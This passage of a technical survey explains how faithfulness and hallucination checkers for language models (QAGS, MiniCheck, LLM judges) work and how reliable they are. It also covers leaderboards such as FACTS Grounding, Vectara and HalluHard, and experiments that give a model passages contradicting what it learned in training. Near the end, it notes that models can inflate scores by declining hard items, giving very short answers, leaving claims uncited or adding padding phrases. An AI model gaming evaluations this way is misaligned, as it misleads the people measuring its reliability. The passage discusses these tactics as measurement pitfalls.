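Each stage can introduce errors. QAGS builds its questions around names and noun phrases, so it is best at catching wrong names, dates and things. If the output said that the clinic closed in 2019, the question might be "When did the clinic close?" The answering model could then return 2019 because the leaflet gives that year for a different event, and the two answers would match.

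To see how often the later stages fail, Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions and their answers, all from one-sentence news summaries. About 9% of the questions made no sense, and another 3% had no answer in the summary they came from. The answering model rarely made mistakes when using the summary, but gave a wrong answer from the article 32.5% of the time. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but shared too few words to count as a match. For example, when asked where archaeologists had found mummified birds, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both are correct, but they have no words in common.

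In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested alternatives for each stage and combined the best into one checker. It compares the source's answer to each question with the phrase in the summary that prompted the question. It also tries to answer each question from the summary, but only to discard questions the summary can't answer. A trained model makes the comparison instead of a count of shared words, so answers can match even when they are worded differently.

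Any question that the source can't answer scores zero. Suppose an output states that a clinic's pharmacy opened in 2019, but the source doesn't mention a pharmacy. If the model had to answer "When did the pharmacy open?", it might pick 2019 because that is the only date in the source, and the unsupported claim would pass. This rule prevents that error but sometimes penalises correct text. One summary correctly stated that "the band" (Twisted Sister) would perform two shows, but the model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, so the sentence scored zero.

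Removing both the screening and the zero rule lowered accuracy on Fabbri and colleagues' validation data by ten percentage points, while replacing the answering model lowered it by less than two. This small drop seems inconsistent with the many wrong answers in QAGS, perhaps because Fabbri and colleagues kept the same model throughout for deciding whether a question had an answer, and much of the difficulty may lie in that decision.

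They also found that fluent questions were not always the most useful. In one summary, Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England football squad. The natural question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" got the answer "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored 0.30. A clumsier question that kept the words about the squad and the date got the answer "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1.00.

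These steps make question-answering checkers slow. On the same hardware, two of them processed 23 and 34 documents a minute, while Laban and colleagues' checkers processed more than 430. The designs also detect different errors, and Fabbri and colleagues got their best results by combining question answering with entailment scores.

### Splitting an output into claims

One sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims. *MiniCheck* (Tang et al., 2024) gives the example of a summary of a television interview, which says that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. This makes four claims, since the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement each apply to both weather and labour. In the interview, the expert accepted that airlines can't control the weather and disagreed only about labour. The claim that experts disagree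 about the weather is therefore unsupported, while the other three are supported. A checker that gives one verdict per sentence should reject the whole sentence.

Claim-level checkers usually have a language model split the output into short statements and then verify each one. Some also split the text they compare it with. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a score of this kind from RAGAS, a widely used set of evaluation tools. To compute it, RAGAS splits both a model's answer and a reference answer into claims. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the model's answer covers.

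With the leaflet as the reference, the output about 2015, 40 beds and a dentist has a precision of 1/3, because the leaflet supports only the number of beds. The leaflet makes two claims, about the opening year and the beds, and the output matches only the second, so recall is 1/2. Recall can therefore detect omissions. RAGAS combines the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.4.

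A claim may be unclear without its context, for instance because it contains a pronoun. Replacing the pronoun with a name can fix this, but a program may insert the wrong name. Suppose a user asks about a dentist called Maria Lopez in a conversation that also mentions the clinic's director, Ana Ruiz, and the model replies, "She joined in 2020." If the program replaces "She" with "Ana Ruiz" instead of "Maria Lopez", it will check a claim that the model never made.

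*BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with this trade-off. Replacing pronouns with names raised the share of relevant documents that a search found, from 57% to 67%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of the final verdicts. Using the wrong name sometimes led the checker to similar sentences in the wrong document.

Park and Zubiaga's own method therefore tests each rewritten claim before using it. An entailment model compares the rewritten claim with the original claim and its conversation, in both directions. The method keeps the lower of the two entailment probabilities, *e*, and the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, *c*. It also measures how similar the original and rewritten claims are, *s*, and calculates:

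score = 0.4*e* + 0.2*s* + 0.4(1 − *c*)

If the score reaches a threshold, the checker uses the rewritten claim. Otherwise, it keeps the original. Suppose, with invented values, that "Maria Lopez joined in 2020" has *e* = 0.5, *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.1. It scores 0.75, which passes the 0.70 threshold that Park and Zubiaga used for verification. If "Ana Ruiz joined in 2020" has *e* = 0.1, *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.6, it scores 0.38 and the checker discards it. Park and Zubiaga gave similarity the smallest weight because a wrong name barely lowers it. The entailment test is strict because a single claim rarely implies everything in the conversation before it.

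If the source is a short document, the checker can read all of it. For longer sources, or answers with no fixed source, it first has to search for relevant passages. If the search misses the supporting passage, a supported claim looks unsupported. When there are several documents, the checker also needs a rule for combining them. Tang and colleagues count a claim as supported if at least one document supports it on its own. Under this rule, a claim passes even if another document contradicts it, but fails if its support is split across two documents.

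Splitting a text into claims also increases the number of comparisons a checker must make. Tang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which biographies of 110 to 150 words each contained 26 to 41 claims, so checking every claim against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. To save money, Gharsallah and colleagues use a large language model only to split the text and a small, ready-made entailment model to verify the claims. Their method, first presented at a 2025 workshop, needs no training data, and users can replace either model when a better one appears.

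### Small models trained for checking

Zha and colleagues introduced AlignScore in 2023 to make small models better at verification, using a wider range of training data than FactCC. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), the data come from seven language tasks: entailment, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, text similarity, document search and summarisation. Zha and colleagues converted every example into a pair of texts and a label for how well the first supports the second. Depending on the task, the label is a yes or no, one of three verdicts, or a number between 0 and 1.

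AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compares each output sentence with each chunk. It then takes the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores, as the simplest version of SummaC does. The larger chunks can hold several neighbouring sentences, so AlignScore could compare a claim with both sentences about the maternity ward at once. A claim that depends on the first and last pages of a report would still be hard to check, because no chunk would contain both.

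Tang and colleagues designed MiniCheck's training data to teach a model to combine sentences. They started with human-written claims and had GPT-3.5 split each into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together. For "The maternity ward opened in 2021", these might be "The clinic opened in 2019" and "The maternity ward opened two years after the clinic". GPT-4 then wrote a document that included the content of all the sentences, and pairing it with the claim gave a supported example.

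To create an unsupported example, GPT-4 wrote another document that left out one of the two sentences. It also checked that the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts didn't support the missing fact. The model therefore received the same claim with two similar documents and opposite verdicts, so it had to detect whether the necessary sentence was present and could not succeed by matching topics or words.

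These documents were artificial, so Tang and colleagues also used real ones. They divided each into three parts, had GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence, and removed sentences from the parts one at a time to see which claims lost their support. They also paired each summary sentence with the other two parts, which might support it less directly.

The two methods produced only about 14,000 examples. For the main version of MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 existing entailment examples that earlier models had misclassified. This version has 770 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In their tests, it was about as accurate as GPT-4 and cost 400 times less to run.

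A small model can come this close because checking is a narrow task. The checker is given the evidence and only has to choose between two verdicts, so it doesn't need to know about the world or write an answer. GPT-4 was needed only to write the training examples, and the small model does the checking. GPT-4's task was also easier than checking finished documents, because it judged each fact against a few short sentences. Any mistakes it made could still end up in the training data.

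MiniCheck evaluates whole sentences, and Tang and colleagues found that it did well without first splitting them into claims. Skipping this step saves many comparisons, but when a sentence fails, the result doesn't show which of its claims was unsupported. MiniCheck also treats contradicted and unsupported claims alike, because contradictions were rare in Tang and colleagues' test data.

### Judges

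A judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains the source, the output, instructions for what counts as an error and a format for the verdict. The instructions have to distinguish agreement with the source from truth. Bao and colleagues warned the human annotators of FaithBench not to confuse "faithful" with "factual", and a judge with extensive world knowledge could make the same mistake.

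Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared three existing prompts. One gives the judge a list of claims to verify. Another, from the FACTS Grounding benchmark, asks about the whole output and requires an answer in JSON, a format that software can read easily. The third asks the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The reasoning may help with claims that combine several facts, but it makes each check longer and more expensive. Tamber and colleagues had to adjust some of the prompts to get clear final verdicts that a program could find and count.

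Tamber and colleagues, many of whom worked at Vectara, then built FaithJudge, a judge that also receives labelled examples from FaithBench. When FaithJudge assesses a new summary, its prompt includes other summaries of the same article, the words that annotators marked in them, the labels for those words and the relevant part of the article. To test it fairly, the researchers gave it nine of an article's ten annotated summaries and had it assess the tenth.

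These examples show the judge where models tend to make mistakes when summarizing that article. If several earlier summaries confused two people with similar careers, the judge can check the new one for the same confusion. The examples also show how strictly the annotators treated additions from general knowledge. Judges given these examples came considerably closer to the human labels on FaithBench.

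However, the method needs human annotations for the same source. It therefore works for a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles, but not for a company that wants to check answers about documents nobody has annotated. Tamber and colleagues extended FaithJudge to question answering and to descriptions of structured data by using another collection with human labels.

Some researchers combine several judges, partly because a judge may share the weaknesses of the model it assesses. FACTS Grounding uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. Combining judges helps more when they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all fail on the same outputs.

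Tamber and colleagues tried majority votes with FaithJudge, and when a vote tied, they counted the summary as containing an error. A vote among three models matched the human labels slightly better than any of the three did alone, but not as well as o3-mini, a stronger model.

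## How reliable the checkers are, and what leaderboards built on them report

Leaderboards rank models using thousands of automatic verdicts, so their value depends on how often those verdicts are right. Researchers test a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels, or by adding known errors to a text and seeing whether the text's score falls.

### Comparing verdicts with human labels

In 2022, Honovich and colleagues assembled TRUE, which combines 11 existing datasets, from summaries to conversations, and converts their labels to "consistent" or "inconsistent". Gharsallah and colleagues explain that earlier tests often measured only whether a checker's average scores ranked whole systems as people did. A checker can rank systems correctly while misjudging many individual texts, so TRUE tests individual examples, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a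 randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so guessing gives 0.5. Checkers based on entailment or question answering did best, well ahead of BERTScore and word overlap.

Tang and colleagues built LLM-AggreFact, a newer collection, from existing datasets to test MiniCheck. Each item pairs a claim with a document and a human label.

The area under the curve doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a checker to accept or reject claims has to choose one. The usual measure is then balanced accuracy, as in FaithBench. Balanced accuracy gives the good items as a group the same weight as the bad ones. Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare, as in this invented test with 950 supported and 50 unsupported claims.

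| | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% | 50% |
| Checker B | 855 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 89.5% | 85% |

Checker A passes everything and is useless, yet it has the higher accuracy. Checker B is much better, but it would still give a poor estimate of how often the model errs. It flags 40 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones, which makes 13.5% of all claims, when the true rate is 5%. If *e* is the true error rate, *s* the share of errors that a checker catches and *f* the share of good claims that it wrongly flags, then:

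measured rate = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

For a model with a true rate of 10%, checker B would give 17%. That model makes twice as many errors as the one with a 5% rate, but its measured rate is only about a quarter higher. The ranking is still right if the checker has the same error rates on both models. But if the better model paraphrases more and the checker wrongly flags 15% of its good claims instead of 10%, its measured rate rises to 18.25% and it ranks below the worse model.

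Tamber and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of many checkers on summaries from four human-labelled datasets. The results below are percentages for verdicts on whole summaries. The two judges were prompted to reason step by step.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini as a judge | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
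| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| AlignScore (larger version) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |

AggreFact's summaries come from systems that predate ChatGPT, and AlignScore did far better on them than on the output of newer models. All the checkers did badly on FaithBench, which uses passages chosen because checkers disagreed on them. FaithJudge, which also receives other, annotated summaries of the same article, reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench with o3-mini as the judge. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content and passed 176 of 203 clean ones.

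### Errors in the human labels

All these scores treat the human label as correct. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) describes a manual review of AggreFact items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the label, and concludes that at least 6% of the benchmark is mislabelled. Honovich and colleagues found a much higher share among the hardest items in TRUE, with annotation errors in 35 of 80 examples that all three of their best checkers got wrong.

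Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, criticise heavy reliance on automatic checkers, using LLM-AggreFact as evidence. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes accurate and largely unambiguous labels, and suggest looking for doubtful labels where a strong checker disagrees with them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar search. Three judges examined checkers' written reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness, and five of the paper's authors then reviewed the items on which all three judges approved the reasoning. This produced ClearFacts, a dataset with corrected labels and no ambiguous items, and GrayFacts, which contains only the ambiguous ones. A low score on ClearFacts means that a checker is making mistakes, but a low score on GrayFacts may only mean that it reads borderline claims differently from the annotators.

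A search that starts from disagreements between the checker and the annotators can't find items that both got wrong. It also changes labels only in the checker's favour, so accuracy measured on the corrected dataset may be too high for that checker and others like it.

### Controlled changes to a text

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the errors themselves. In 2021, a framework called GO FIGURE tested ten automatic measures by inserting more and more errors into reference summaries. ROUGE sometimes gave a higher score to the summary with more errors.

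Gharsallah and colleagues applied the idea to longer answers in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, which appeared in September 2026 but reports the same experiments as their 2025 workshop paper. They took 100 questions with reference answers from a collection of Google searches. A language model paraphrased each answer and then produced four wrong versions, each with more errors than the last. In one example, the mildest version changes the adoption date of the American Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, the next also changes the year to 1781, and in the worst the colonies break away from Spain.

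Two evaluators checked these alterations by comparing them with an expert's versions for 20 questions, without knowing which were which. They favoured opposite versions in 2 of the 80 comparisons between altered answers, and most comparisons ended in a tie.

A good checker's score should fall as errors accumulate. Kendall's tau measures how well the scores put the versions in the right order. Five versions make ten pairs, so if nine pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. All the correlations are negative, so the table omits the minus signs.

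| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six models acting as judges | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| A language model splits the text and an entailment model verifies the claims | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

The methods that split answers into claims clearly did better. The choice of language model doesn't fully explain the gap, because Llama 3.3 reached a Kendall's tau of 0.86 as a judge and 0.94 when it only split the text. However, the test suits claim-splitting methods, because its errors accumulate fact by fact and RAGAS bases its score on how many facts match. The judges were also fairly small models that anyone can download, and Gharsallah and colleagues did not test the recent models that reason at length before answering.

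Tamber and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4o, which averaged 77.4% when it judged whole summaries but 73.0% when it verified lists of claims. They asked whether a summary contained any error, while Gharsallah and colleagues asked how wrong an answer was, and compared it with a short reference answer instead of a source document. Splitting a text into claims may therefore help more with grading how wrong it is than with detecting whether it contains an error.

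Edits that add no errors should not change a checker's score, so they are also a useful test. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs that were common in the highest-scoring summaries and tested whether empty phrases built from them, such as "the document discusses", could raise a score. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, such additions can inflate scores from AlignScore and MiniCheck, while prompted judges are fairly resistant. They argue that this is compatible with their own findings, since a checker may track real errors closely and still respond to padding, but they did not test for padding themselves.

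Judges that resist padding can still miss errors. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2024 study called FBI, in which judges failed, in more than half of cases on average, to notice that an answer had been deliberately made worse.

### A weak link with human scores in medicine

Checkers that work on news may fail on specialised text. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small entailment model compared every sentence of each summary with the trial record, and Williams averaged the entailment probabilities for each summary. One annotator scored 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, such as numerical accuracy and the absence of unsupported claims.

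The average entailment probability was the best of three automatic scores, but its rank correlation with the overall human score was only 0.304, where 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries in the same order. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.53, because there were so few summaries. For unsupported claims, which the annotator considered the most serious problem, the correlation was −0.058, indistinguishable from zero.

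Williams suggests that a plausible addition can get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. A good entailment model should give such a sentence a low score, since the record doesn't imply it. Part of the problem may be that Williams gave the model the whole trial record at once. Earlier entailment checkers failed on long documents when used this way, before SummaC compared sentences in pairs. Average entailment was only 0.16 to 0.25 across the three models, so even well-supported sentences probably scored low, which makes it hard to tell good summaries from bad ones by their scores.

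This weakens Williams's other main result, that giving the models related medical abstracts raised average entailment by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a rise this small is statistically significant, but a human reader may not notice any difference.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding to test whether models can give long answers based on a document. Each test item contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. The topics include finance, medicine and law. The item writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

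Each answer has to pass two checks by judges:

- **Grounding:** every claim that needs support must have it in the prompt. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer.
- **Eligibility:** the answer must deal adequately with the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell and the model replies only that the company "faced challenges", the answer fails even if the document supports it.

The score is the share of answers that pass both checks, averaged over the judges. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe version 2, which keeps the test items but revises the judges' prompt and replaces the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They tested candidate judges on 320 human-rated answers. The published percentages imply the following counts and balanced accuracies.

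| Judge | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers caught | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 249 of 252 | 10 of 68 | 81% | 57% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 223 of 252 | 20 of 68 | 76% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 198 of 252 | 19 of 68 | 68% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 76% | 66% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 72% | 70% |

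Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest accuracy because it passed almost everything, as checker A did. Cheng and colleagues chose judges with a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers, so a judge could not score well by passing almost everything. The new judges catch far more ungrounded answers, but they also reject more good ones. If their error rates were the same on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded and eligible would score only about 78%.

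In December 2025, Google combined FACTS Grounding with three other tests, which cover questions about images, factual recall without a search tool, and web search. The overall FACTS score is the average of the four test scores. Kaggle, a data science platform, runs the evaluations and keeps some test items private so that developers can't train on them. These are some of the paper's results, with 95% confidence intervals for grounding.

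| Model | FACTS score | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 ± 2.1 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 ± 2.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 ± 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 ± 2.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro led the suite because of its results in recall and search. It came fourth in grounding, behind its predecessor, although its score is too close to those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the three reliably. The grounding score is therefore more useful than the overall score for choosing a model that stays close to a document.

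Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies, Google and OpenAI, because models tend to favour their own outputs. The same companies make the four models with the best grounding scores, but two OpenAI models, o3 and o4 mini, came last, so the rankings don't prove favouritism. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead in grounding with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

### Vectara's leaderboard

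Since 2023, Vectara has ranked models by how faithfully they summarise. It has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a hallucination checker and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and the post announcing its new leaderboard ends by recommending both.

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words and eventually covered more than 130 models. Its checker was HHEM, a small model trained to detect unsupported content. HHEM's open version averaged 65.8% in Tamber and colleagues' comparison. As models improved, their scores bunched together at the top, and in late 2025 Vectara introduced a harder test.

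The new dataset has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and technology. Roughly half are complex texts, such as a passage from a technical manual about how a chip starts up. The model is prompted to summarize each article using only its text, to draw no inferences and to keep the summary below 20% of the article's length. A commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

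The prompt also gives models a fixed sentence for declining to summarise a text that is unreadable or insufficient. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes an answer rate, the share of articles the model summarised.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Longer and more complex articles produced higher rates. Some of that increase could come from errors by the checker, which also has to read the longer text. Vectara's post doesn't compare the commercial HHEM with human labels. The articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to tune models to them but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

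### HalluHard and later turns

Both leaderboards test single answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations that start from 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming. After each answer, another language model generates a follow-up question based on the conversation. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

Except in programming, where citations are less common, a judge searches the web for each cited source, reads the full text where necessary, and gives separate verdicts on whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but claimed that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

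On about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, the judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the source existed and 87.9% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time. None of these figures is corrected for chance agreement.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, got about 30% of claims wrong. Without search, the same model got about 60% wrong. Fan and colleagues found that errors became more frequent in later turns, which they attribute to models building on their earlier mistakes. The follow-up questions may also contribute if they ask for more obscure details. Each follow-up question depends on the previous answers, so different models face different questions after the first turn.

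### Why the rates are not comparable

Vectara's 3.3% and HalluHard's 30% can't be compared directly, because Vectara counts summaries with at least one detected problem, while HalluHard mostly counts individual claims. If each claim in a summary has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that the summary contains an error is 6% with three claims and 18% with ten. FACTS Grounding also counts whole answers, but it fails some for being unhelpful even though they contain no unsupported claims.

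Scores also depend on the texts and the checker. Most models' hallucination rates rose when Vectara changed its dataset. Vectara attributes the rise to the harder articles, but it also changed the prompt and used the commercial version of its checker. FACTS Grounding kept its test items but changed its judges, so a model could score lower in version 2 than in version 1 without having become worse. Even within one leaderboard, small differences in rank may come from the checker's mistakes.

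Models can also improve their scores by refusing difficult tasks. Suppose two models each make errors in 2% of summaries of easy articles and 30% of summaries of hard ones, and the test has 800 easy articles and 200 hard ones. A model that summarises everything has 76 faulty summaries out of 1,000, or 7.6%. If the other declines 50 of the hard articles, it has 61 out of 950, or 6.4%, although it is no more reliable. It still answers 95% of the time, which is the minimum for Vectara's chart of the best models.

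Very short answers have a similar effect because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Vectara publishes the average summary length so that readers can take this into account, and the original leaderboard treated responses of five words or fewer as refusals. In HalluHard, the judge considers only cited claims, so a model could avoid scrutiny by leaving doubtful claims uncited. The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding addresses evasion more directly by failing answers that avoid the request, but it also makes the score depend on how much detail the judges expect.

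## Experiments where the input contradicts what the model learned in training

A model's output can agree with its source without coming from it. If a model is given a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 and answers that the country fought Germany, the answer may have come from the passage or from training. Researchers call what a model learned in training its *parametric knowledge*, because it is stored in the model's parameters. To find out which one the model used, they supply a passage that contradicts its parametric knowledge and check which of the two the answer matches.

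A related method removes information instead of changing it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs a passage that contains the answer with one that lacks the key fact. A model that relies on its input should answer from the first passage and decline to answer from the second, so a correct answer when the key fact is missing suggests the model drew on its training.

### The design and the memorisation ratio

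Researchers start with questions that the model answers correctly without a document. They then alter a passage so that it supports a different answer, and ask again with the passage in the prompt. Each new answer matches the altered passage, the model's original answer, or neither.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised such counts as a memorisation ratio:

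memorisation ratio = remembered answers / (remembered answers + passage-following answers)

Suppose that, of a model's 100 answers, 62 follow the passage, 28 follow the training and 10 do neither. The ratio leaves out those 10, so it is 28 / (28 + 62), or 0.31. A second model with 31 answers that follow the passage, 14 that follow the training and 55 that do neither also has a ratio of 0.31 (14/45), although far more of its answers to the altered passages follow neither source.

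A low ratio may mean that the model set aside what it remembered, or that it never knew the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio cannot distinguish these cases. Asking each question without a document first largely rules out the second explanation, but Longpre and colleagues used a weaker filter. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, which it could have done just by reading.

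### Swapped names and coherent passages

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early family of language models, to answer questions with the help of one retrieved passage. They then used a program to replace every mention of the answer in a passage with another name of the same kind. In one altered passage, for example, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The method was imperfect, as human graders picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages they checked, compared with 91% of the originals.

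The memorisation ratio was 0.30 on questions from the training data and 0.27 on new questions whose answers had appeared in that data, but only about 0.02 on new questions with unfamiliar answers. On familiar material, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 0.15 for the smallest model to at least 0.5 for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

Much of this reliance on memory came from the training method. Models trained with less relevant passages relied more on memory, presumably because those passages had often not helped them answer. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 0.30 to 0.03, and accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 0.04 on the same question collection for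 a system trained with many passages per question.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models may also disregard passages because swapping names makes them incoherent. For example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produces a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. They therefore asked each model a question, had it write out the background to its answer, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. They used an entailment model to confirm that each passage supported its intended answer.

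The models could now choose their remembered answer, the opposing answer or "uncertain". These are the memorisation ratios for different mixtures of passages, on questions about named people, places and works.

| Passages for the remembered answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
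| 2 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Both models almost always gave up their own answer when all the evidence opposed it. GPT-4 kept its answer half the time when one passage supported it, even if two others opposed it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A more charitable reading is that the remembered answer counts as one more piece of evidence, which would make the split two against two.

The ratio shows which source the model followed, but not whether that source was right. Xie and colleagues deliberately kept questions that the models had answered wrongly from memory, and GPT-4 got almost half of this collection wrong. For example, one model gave the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal* from memory, and the passage written to contradict its answer named the right one, Otto Preminger.

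### ClashEval and FaithEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, test whether a model gives the correct answer when a passage contradicts the model's own answer. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, news and sports records, and changed the answer in each passage by graded amounts. The test also includes cases where the passage is right and the model's own answer is wrong, so a model can't get a perfect score by ignoring every passage.

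The table covers the opposite case, where the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong. The ratios are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Followed the passage | Kept its own answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 0.27 |

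Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 had nearly the same ratio, but Llama 3 gave an answer from neither source about twice as often. When only the passage was right, Claude Opus and GPT-4o both followed it about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at rejecting bad passages without rejecting good ones.

Models were more likely to follow a passage when its error was small than when it was large. Without a passage, GPT-4o dated a congressman's appointment as committee chairman to 1975, one year too early. It switched to 1965 when the passage gave that year, but stayed with 1975 when the passage gave 1899 or 2053. Models also followed the passage less when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. In the subject area where this effect was strongest, each rise of ten percentage points in that probability lowered the rate of following the passage by about 4.5 points. GPT-4 was also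 less likely to follow the passage under a prompt that allowed it to use its judgement than under one that required strict adherence.

*FaithEval* (2024) rewards agreement with a given passage even when the passage is false. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that includes FaithEval, the benchmark has 4,992 items in three tasks. In one, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In another, the documents disagree and the model should report a conflict. In the third, the passage contradicts common sense or established fact, and the model should give the answer supported by the passage.

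The best model from each of seven organisations scored between 30.3% and 76.8% on the three tasks combined, and larger models were not necessarily more faithful. The combined score mixes different abilities, since declining to guess has little to do with repeating a false claim from a passage. Bang and colleagues report that models had particular trouble with the false passages and often answered from common sense instead.

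### Plausibility and instructions in newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the apparent contradictions among earlier results to differences in the task, the number of sources, and the quality and amount of evidence. Experiments on newer models deliberately vary some of these conditions.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models. The study counted a model as knowing an answer only if the model gave it under several wordings of the question and rejected the alternatives. The researchers used existing datasets for passages that agreed with the answer and passages that plausibly contradicted it. They then had a language model rewrite the agreeing passages into absurd contradictions. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction attributes them to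 Mars's gravity, and an absurd one attributes them to a dance party.

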